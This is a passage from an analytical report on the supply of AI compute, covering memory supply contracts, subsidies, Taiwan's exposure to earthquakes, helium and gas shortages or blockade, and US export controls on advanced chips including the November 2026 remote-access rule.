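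Guarantees like these lower o, the supplier's loss on an idle unit. In the foundry example, if customers cover half of that loss, the supplier's target rises from 60 to 75 percent. They would have to cover five sixths of it to raise the target to the 90 percent that is best for the whole chain. Micron's deposits and commitments are worth roughly a fifth of the minimum value of its contracts, so its protection depends mostly on whether customers can pay the rest.

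A customer's guarantee is least reliable when suppliers would need it, because customers are most likely to run out of money when AI demand collapses. The Korea Times (2026) reported in May that chip executives and investors were still asking how to stop customers from cancelling, and that suppliers and customers had discussed prepayments of 30 to 40 percent. Edaily warns that long-term contracts could become a burden if demand fades, and that a rush to sign them has often been a sign of a bubble in other industries. A guarantee from Microsoft is worth more than one from a young AI company that depends on new investors, particularly after credit tightened in autumn 2026.

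Customers can go further and pay for the plant. TrendForce's *Big Tech Reportedly Moves In on SK hynix* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that technology companies offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix and share the cost of equipment. Epoch AI reports that the offers included EUV machines. This would remove much of SK Hynix's financial risk, but the company may not want to tie a line to one customer. Customer funding also cannot increase the supply of EUV machines in the short run, so it may mostly affect who gets the memory.

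In July, NVIDIA and SK Group announced a plan worth more than $500 billion that includes a long-term memory partnership with SK Hynix (NVIDIA, 2026). The total is a poor guide to new memory capacity because it also covers a data center complex of up to 2 gigawatts, and the companies had signed only letters of intent.

Suppliers may also finance their customers. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, reports industry discussion of memory makers giving financial support to AI customers. This could protect orders in the short term, but if a customer failed, the supplier would lose its loan as well as the order. Such support would therefore increase the supplier's loss from a slump, whereas prepayments reduce it. When an analyst asked Wei in July whether TSMC would finance its customers' customers, he said it had no such arrangements so far.

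Even good contracts don't make plants faster to build. SBS Star's *Micron Announces 16 Long-Term Agreements* reports that Mehrotra expects the memory shortage to ease only gradually by 2028. Micron's new plant in Idaho is due in mid-2027 and those in New York between 2028 and 2030. If the contracts work, their main effect may be to keep memory makers from cutting investment in the next slump the way they did in 2023.

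### Subsidies and new entrants

Governments can also share the cost of a plant. The US offers chipmakers a tax credit worth 35 percent of qualifying investment. If the foundry's loss of 1 per idle unit is entirely plant cost, the credit reduces that loss to 0.65 and raises the profit on each unit sold from 1.5 to 1.85. The newsvendor target then rises from 60 to 74 percent.

The real effect on world capacity is probably smaller. Some of the money goes to plants that companies would have built anyway, perhaps in another country, and some makes up for higher costs in the US. TSMC expects its overseas plants to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years. A subsidy may still be worthwhile as protection against the loss of production in Taiwan, but that is a different goal from making compute cheaper or more plentiful.

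A new competitor would build plants of its own and also give TSMC more reason to expand. Customers could take orders that TSMC cannot fill to the competitor, and might move their later orders there too. If this doubled the cost of a missed sale from 1.5 to 3, the foundry's target would rise from 60 to 75 percent. Thompson therefore thinks that cloud companies and chip designers should help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative, even at considerable expense.

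Each of TSMC's customers has a reason to let others move orders to a rival foundry. A company that moves a chip to Intel pays for the new design and risks a delay or a worse product, while its competitors also benefit if TSMC responds by building more. Intel and Samsung need large orders to justify their investment. Long-term purchase commitments from several customers at once could provide those orders, but moving their designs to another foundry would still take years.

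New foundries could even reduce the number of accelerators made at first. They need EUV machines, and ASML's next announced capacity expansion is for 2028. Until then, any machine a new foundry gets would otherwise go to TSMC or a memory maker, and a foundry with lower yields would make fewer working chips with it.

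## The risk of making most advanced chips in Taiwan

Having only a few suppliers slows the growth of compute in normal years. Making most advanced chips in Taiwan adds the risk that a single event could stop most production at once. The two problems have different remedies. A new foundry in Taiwan would give TSMC competition without making the island less important, while a TSMC plant in Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC.

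### Earthquakes

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, hit the island's east coast on 3 April 2024. TSMC evacuated some factories and had more than 70 percent of its tools running again within ten hours. It told investors later that month that all the tools had recovered by the end of the third day. The company scrapped some wafers and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance. A weaker quake in January 2025, much closer to the factories in Tainan, cost it about NT$5.3 billion.

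When an earthquake hits a chip factory, the ruined wafers can be a bigger loss than the downtime. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to make, so at 2025 volumes TSMC has around 850,000 wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in process at any time. A quake that ruined them all would destroy three months of output even if every machine survived.

TSMC expected to make up most of the production it lost in April 2024 within the same quarter. Recovering that quickly would be harder now that its 3 nm lines have no spare capacity. Damage to the machines would be worse, because replacing half of the world's EUV machines would take about two years at ASML's current output.

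TSMC's main sites in Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung are spread along the west coast, so a single earthquake is less likely to stop them all. But most 3 nm production is in Tainan, and the largest accelerator designs are moving to that node.

### How chipmakers coped with the loss of Qatari helium

The 2026 war with Iran tested how well chipmakers cope with losing an imported material, helium. Its uses in chip factories include cooling wafers during etching, which no other gas does as well. Producers separate helium from natural gas, which is typically less than one percent helium, so a few very large gas plants supply much of the world.

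Iranian drones and missiles hit the Ras Laffan site in Qatar on 28 February, and QatarEnergy stopped production there two days later. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, this removed about 30 percent of the world's helium supply and one of only two plants able to make semiconductor-grade helium. The Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reported that about 200 of the special containers that carry the gas were also stranded in the Strait of Hormuz, and that repositioning and refilling them could take months.

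Estimates of how much Taiwan depends on Qatar for helium conflict. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. The Taipei Times (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says Qatar supplies only a third of Taiwan's helium. Technical Review Middle East, a trade magazine, says South Korea gets around 65 percent of its helium from Qatar and describes Taiwan as somewhat less dependent. Hsiao's figure covers all rare gases, which may explain part of the gap, but it is still hard to reconcile with the Taipei Times figure.

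Even so, the helium shortage did not visibly reduce chip output. In April TSMC told investors that it had a safety stock and several helium suppliers in different regions, and expected no near-term effect on operations (TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Its revenue then rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $46.7 billion in the third. Higher prices account for some of that increase, but TSMC could not have grown so fast if it had been short of helium.

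Large chipmakers typically hold several months' supply of helium and recycle part of what they use, and some South Korean companies had longer-term deals for American gas. By July the US had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Chipmakers can also pay far more for helium than most other users, because it is a tiny part of the cost of a chip.

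The helium shortage had not ended. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own supply, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026). Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30 percent of world supply was still cut off in November. Chipmakers apparently coped with the shortage by buying helium that would otherwise have gone to others, much as AI companies have done with wafers and memory. That works when one supplier fails, but a blockade of Taiwan would cut off every supplier at once.

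### Gas for Taiwan's power stations

Taiwan imports around 96 percent of its energy. Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by tanker, generated nearly 48 percent of its electricity in 2025. Qatar supplied 34 percent of that gas, enough for about 16 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), by the French think tank Ifri. TSMC alone uses almost 10 percent of Taiwan's electricity, according to the Atlantic Council.

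LNG is difficult to store, and Taiwan keeps only an 11-day reserve. If only Qatar's 34 percent share is missing, that reserve can fill the gap for about 32 days, which gave the government roughly a month to find other cargoes. According to Ifri, the state-owned importer, CPC, diverted shipments from countries such as the US and Australia, and the state absorbed the higher prices. By May, Taiwan had secured enough gas through September and had reported no electricity shortages since the war began (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026)).

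Chip factories would probably be among the last to lose power. Oxford Economics' *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026) notes that when reserves tighten, Taiwanese authorities have historically favoured strategic industries over households and lower-value manufacturers. Since about half of Taiwan's electricity comes from sources other than gas, the government could in principle keep TSMC running for some time by rationing everyone else's power.

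Taiwan's reserve of liquefied natural gas (LNG) will rise to 14 days' supply starting in 2027. Taiwan also plans to buy 25 percent of its LNG from the US by 2029, up from about 10 percent in 2025, and holds 40 days' supply of coal, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. American gas would help if the Strait of Hormuz closed again, but not if Taiwan were blockaded, because the tankers would still have to reach the island.

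### Blockade or war

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. In a full blockade, the island would have to rely on its stocks of gas, coal and chemicals. Finished accelerators are light and valuable enough to send by air, so a blockade of ships alone might not stop exports immediately. But the factories would still run short of materials and spare parts.

A war could stop Taiwan's chip factories even if nobody attacked them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the factories do depend on foreign suppliers. ASML and other toolmakers keep their own engineers on site to maintain the machines.

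Published estimates of the damage vary widely because they assume different events and count different losses. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) estimated that electronic device makers would lose about $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's foundries stopped completely for a year. If the stoppage were permanent, it estimated that replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC's sales have nearly quadrupled since 2020, so both dollar figures are probably much too low now.

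The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade stopping Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting any sanctions or military response. Most of that was the revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics included the wider effects and estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by 5 percent in the first year, and that a war involving the US would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output. Much of the war figure comes from lost trade with China and falling financial markets, so it is a poor guide to the value of the chips alone.

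### What a year without Taiwan would do to compute

None of these studies estimates how much compute the world would have during a halt in production. A simple calculation helps, because a halt would stop the supply of new accelerators but leave the installed ones running.

Suppose the installed stock of AI accelerators is 100 and has been doubling every year, so 100 more would normally arrive over the next 12 months. If Taiwan makes 90 percent of new accelerators and its production stops for the whole year, only 10 arrive, and the stock ends the year at 110 instead of 200. Total compute is still 10 percent higher than before the halt, but 45 percent lower than it would have been.

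For a share h of new supply lost over the year and a normal growth rate g, the stock as a fraction of its normal path is

(1 + (1 − h)g)/(1 + g)

With h = 0.9 and g = 1, this is 1.1/2, or 55 percent. A halt causes a larger loss when compute has been growing faster. If the stock had been tripling, as it did in 2025, g would be 2 and the result would be 1.2/3, or 40 percent.

Shorter halts do less damage. If deliveries are spread evenly over the year and the stock would normally double, the results are:

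| Months of supply lost | Stock at the end of the year | Shortfall from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 177.5 | 11% |
| 6 | 155 | 23% |
| 12 | 110 | 45% |

A halt in chip production can eliminate more months of supply than the halt lasts. If TSMC stopped for three months and lost every wafer in process, about six months of supply would be gone. Its production lines would be empty when it restarted, so the first accelerators would ship roughly six months later.

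If the stock resumed doubling after a year-long halt, it would reach 200 about ten months late. This estimate is optimistic because TSMC would also have lost a year of building new factories in Taiwan.

AI services would therefore keep running through a halt, but new models and customers would have to share a stock of compute that had barely grown. If a tenth of the installed chips failed during the year, the stock would not grow at all. Companies that already own many chips would be in a much stronger position than those waiting for deliveries, and the price of renting chips would presumably rise steeply. Owners would also keep chips they had planned to retire.

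### Production outside Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4 nm-class chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Its output is still small by TSMC's standards. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each were a 1-square-centimetre phone processor, they would need about 170,000 wafers, equal to 5 percent of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025. Many Apple chips are smaller than that, but this estimate leaves out the chips the factory makes for Nvidia and AMD.

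*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona factory in 2025, but that the tools were due to arrive only in the last quarter of 2026, and the third factory's in September 2027. The second factory should make 3 nm chips in volume in 2027, nearly five years after TSMC began doing so in Taiwan. The third should make 2 nm chips by the end of the decade, which TSMC started making in Taiwan in late 2025. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date.

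This lag is deliberate. Wei said in April that TSMC prioritizes its newest node when allocating land in Taiwan because early production requires close work with research and development. When all the announced plants are finished, Arizona should have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond. That would be a large change, but most of the remaining capacity would still be in Taiwan.

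TSMC plans to build a 3 nm factory in Japan and, according to 张's transcript, said in October that it was evaluating sites in Texas. Samsung makes most of its advanced chips in South Korea and is building a factory in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to have $16.5 billion of AI chips made there. Intel began making chips with its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025. These plants would still supply some advanced chips if production in Taiwan stopped, but they could not quickly start making the chips designed by Nvidia or Google.

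### Why Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan

A wafer made in Arizona is of little use in a crisis if it has to be packaged in Taiwan. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Nvidia's first American-made GB300 chips were still being flown there for packaging in July 2026. Until CoWoS or a good substitute is available elsewhere at scale, a halt in Taiwan would stop these accelerators too. The 10 percent of supply that survives in the example above may therefore be too high for 2026.

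TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. DQI's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production* describes two plants, one for stacking chips and mounting them on a wafer, and the other for CoPoS, TSMC's panel-based successor to CoWoS. In June TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Amkor said in 2025 that its new plant there would start production in early 2028. If these schedules hold, some accelerators could go from wafer to finished package in the US starting around 2028.

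TSMC is also adding packaging capacity in Taiwan, where it is turning Taibao, a small city in the south, into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*. Taiwan's share of packaging may therefore fall slowly even after the American plants open.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also depends partly on Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea, but TSMC makes the base die at the bottom of some newer stacks. A halt in Taiwanese chip production could therefore delay some of the HBM that an American packaging plant would need.

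### Tariffs and the cost of spreading production

The US has used the threat of tariffs to attract chip factories. In January 2026 it imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those bound for American data centers, so the tariff had little direct effect on compute there. A trade agreement with Taiwan the same month gave chipmakers a stronger reason to build in the US. While a Taiwanese company is building a US plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of the national-security tariffs on chips. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

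The agreement also provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the supply chain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the deal for TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona, which raised its planned total there to $265 billion. TSMC attributes the expansion to demand from its American customers, and the deal and the demand probably both contributed.

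Broader tariffs would cost data centers less than a one-year delay would. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100-megawatt US data center worth about $10 billion over its life. A hypothetical 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it, would reduce that value by $172 million. Opening a year late would cost about $550 million.

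American wafers also cost more to make. Analysts cited by TrendForce expected TSMC to raise prices at its US factories by an amount that could exceed 10 percent. 三立新聞網 reported that Wei confirmed in October 2026 that prices vary by production location. A 10 percent increase would add only about $90 to the cost of an accelerator, which AI companies would hardly notice.

TSMC bears a larger cost. It expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the early stages, or $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year at 2026 sales. As a rough comparison, suppose these factories could prevent 30 percent of the $490 billion loss that device makers would suffer in a one-year halt. The expected savings would exceed the midpoint of TSMC's cost if the yearly chance of a halt were above about 3 percent. If the loss were twice as large, the threshold would be about 1.5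 percent.

The comparison sets TSMC's lost profit against other companies' lost revenue, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale. It also assumes that the overseas plants can package the chips they make. But TSMC pays to spread production while its customers get most of the benefit, as with new capacity in general, so left to itself it would probably spread production less than they would like.

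## What US export controls restrict

An accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a customer ships to Malaysia may still need a US government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists the goods, destinations, buyers and uses that require a license, but it sets no production quotas. How hard a license is to get depends on the policy BIS uses to review the application. BIS refuses nearly everyone under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review".

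The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the US, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Many of the chip rules apply to Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is the most important of them for AI chips. BIS lists Macau separately.

The controls' stated aims are mostly military. In 2024 BIS argued that advanced AI could improve military planning, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and could help governments track their citizens. In November 2026 it added cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction to the risks it cited.

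### How US law reaches chips made abroad

US export rules cover goods shipped from the US and American goods anywhere in the world. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product usually falls outside them if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few destinations. An accelerator made in Taiwan might contain no American parts, so these provisions alone would leave out most of the world's supply.

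The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to items made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or made them in a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology. TSMC uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, and most chip designers use American design software. The rule therefore covers practically every advanced accelerator. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that this probably included Huawei's Ascend accelerators, even when a Chinese foundry had made them.

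One version of the rule covers advanced chips based on their technical properties. Another covers anything made for certain companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a license to receive controlled goods. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the list, so foundries needed a license before sending them chips (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

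BIS can put a Taiwanese or Malaysian company on the Entity List for ignoring the rule, even if the company doubts that American law should apply to it. A chipmaker that lost its American tools, spare parts and software as a result could not operate for long.

### Chips, memory, machines and foundry services

The controls on finished chips cover accelerators above certain performance thresholds and the servers that contain them. In December 2024 BIS added HBM sold separately. Exporters need a license for stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. Each stack on Nvidia's B300 delivers about 1,000 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so current HBM is far above the threshold. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, BIS applies the chip thresholds instead.

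BIS controls exports of specific types of chipmaking tools. It also requires a license for far less specialised American goods if they are going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, which for logic chips means the 16/14 nm generation or newer. American citizens and residents need permission to support such factories, even if the equipment is foreign. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export EUV machines to China. The American rules of December 2024 exempt many machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan because both countries have similar controls.

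Foundry services need a different approach because a foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for, and the customer may be acting for someone else. In 2024, dies that TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei accelerators. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip of the 16/14 nm generation or newer is a restricted data center chip unless it can show otherwise.

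It can do so if BIS has approved the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A phone processor has around 20 billion transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so transistor count distinguishes phone chips from AI chips fairly well.

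### Total processing performance

BIS measures the speed of a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second. Each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. If a chip supports several sizes, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

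An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which half of the numbers are zero, but BIS doesn't use those speeds to calculate TPP.

By the manufacturers' published specifications, some important chips compare as follows:

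| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China, and the A100 is just above that threshold. A buyer could get around a limit on speed alone by combining many small chips, so BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under the same control if its density is at least 5.92. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

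A second, lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS set these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 in the first test. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 in the second.

TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can generate text. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but about 20 percent more memory bandwidth. A limit on TPP therefore restricts training more than it restricts running a finished model.

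### From the first controls to the H200

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines for China |
| October 2023 | BIS adopts TPP and performance density and covers more countries |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM and more types of machines |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The government requires a license for the H20 |
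| May 2025 | BIS abandons the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government says it will license the H20 after all |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | President Trump allows sales of the H200, and BIS changes its licensing policy |
| May 2026 | BIS issues a notice on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds five countries |

The 2022 rule applied to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange criterion, so the controls covered both new chips. It also required licenses for more destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and for companies anywhere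 with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The May 2026 notice therefore concerned subsidiaries that the controls already covered.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing to almost the whole world. The US and 18 close allies would have had few restrictions. Most other countries would each have had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although companies could apply for more. BIS also planned to control the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models.

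On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But the text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of its provisions repeated older guidance, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

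BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. It did so for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, a reversal that also required no published rule.

BIS moved export applications to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits, though the MI325X is only just below the one on TPP. The B200 exceeds both. The policy also includes conditions meant to protect supply for American buyers.

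The easier treatment covers only chips exported from the US to China or Macau. Shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026). On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the suspension lapse, exporters will need licenses to supply many more Chinese companies, even if the chip thresholds stay the same.

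### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s for a foreign data center could often rent them there. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, considerably restricts such rentals. No amendments had been reported by early December.

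BIS still does not require a license for the rental itself. It requires one for supplying the chips if the supplier knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

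Compute becomes significant above 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H100s the limit works out as

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or roughly 760. About 334 B200s would also reach it. Renting 758 H100s at the late November price of $2.95 an hour would cost about $20 million a year, so this is a small cluster by the standards of a large AI company.

A cluster of 758 chips as fast as the H800 can still train a capable model, though slowly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which would take such a cluster about five months. V3 is an old model by late 2026, and the figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the comparison supports BIS's view that a cluster of this size can be useful for training.

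Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. BIS adds up the compute in "linked" data centers, meaning those that share resources and balance work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The *de minimis* exception does not apply. This control does not cover HBM sold separately or compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. An operator that also rents the same chips to a Chinese company for training would need to keep that use separate from the recommender work.

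The control also applies when a data center changes customers after buying its chips. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for local companies and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. It would need a license, even though the chips never leave the building.

Operators that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Public comments close on 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to revise the rule before the license deadline.

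A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them to a restricted buyer. Buyers with a US headquarters or an ultimate US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A US cloud company can therefore bring B200s into its Malaysian data center without this license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But the exemption does not cover the control on remote access, so the US company may still need a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

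BIS also tightened the foundry rule, so chip designers in countries where advanced chips require a license now have fewer ways to show that a design is not a restricted accelerator. This closes a possible workaround in which a company orders accelerators of its own design from a foundry instead of buying Nvidia's.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, but it still applies the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips worldwide. Countries that tolerate evasion could face new license requirements or restrictions on what they sell to the US.

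### Objections to the rules as law

Before the November rule, BIS had twice advised that cloud computing was outside its rules. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)), which also suggests the earlier use was legal, since a loophole is normally something the law allows. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that relied on the old advice would have a good argument against punishment for what it did before November.

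A broader objection is that renting out a computer is a service, while the 2018 act deals with exports, reexports and transfers of goods and technology. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law was unclear.

BIS has a reasonable case for restricting how buyers use new chips, because it has long attached conditions to the use of exported goods. It also has a reasonable case when chips change customers, since its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change of use or user. Its case is weakest for a data center that bought its chips years ago and still serves the same Chinese customer, because the chips haven't moved and their use and user haven't changed. That may be why BIS threatens the operator with restrictions on future exports.

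Critics can also object to how the government made the rule, because it took effect on publication and companies could comment only afterwards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act to skip the usual notice. The act exempts export controls from the notice requirement, so this is a better objection to the policy than to its legality.

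BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS still issued the rule under its own authority, so who drafted it might not matter in court. But companies now need answers about linked data centers and changes of use from BIS, which did not write the text.

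The sales that the government has allowed raise a different legal problem. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 act forbids fees for license applications. H200 chips have to pass through the US on their way from Taiwan to China, and the 25 percent tariff of January 2026 applies when they arrive. This arrangement is easier to defend because the tariff is formally a tax on imports.

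Foreign governments object to the reach of the controls. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). US allies and industry had already protested the AI Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, accepted in its comments on that rule that export controls are an important tool for national security, so it disagreed with the government about their design.

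Few of these objections are likely to get a full hearing in court soon. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal rules, so challengers are mostly limited to claiming that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. A data center operator that wants to keep buying American chips has good reason to apply for a license or drop the customer, even if it thinks the rule is unlawful.

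## How the controls limit China's supply of compute

US export controls reduce China's supply of compute in four ways. They limit how many accelerators Chinese companies can legally import, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder for those companies to rent compute abroad. The controls also limit Chinese manufacturers' access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which might otherwise help them make up the shortfall.

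### Fewer legal imports

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero in 2026. Chinese companies now also need Beijing's approval to buy the H200, so US restrictions are no longer the only obstacle. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which suggest that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by about May.

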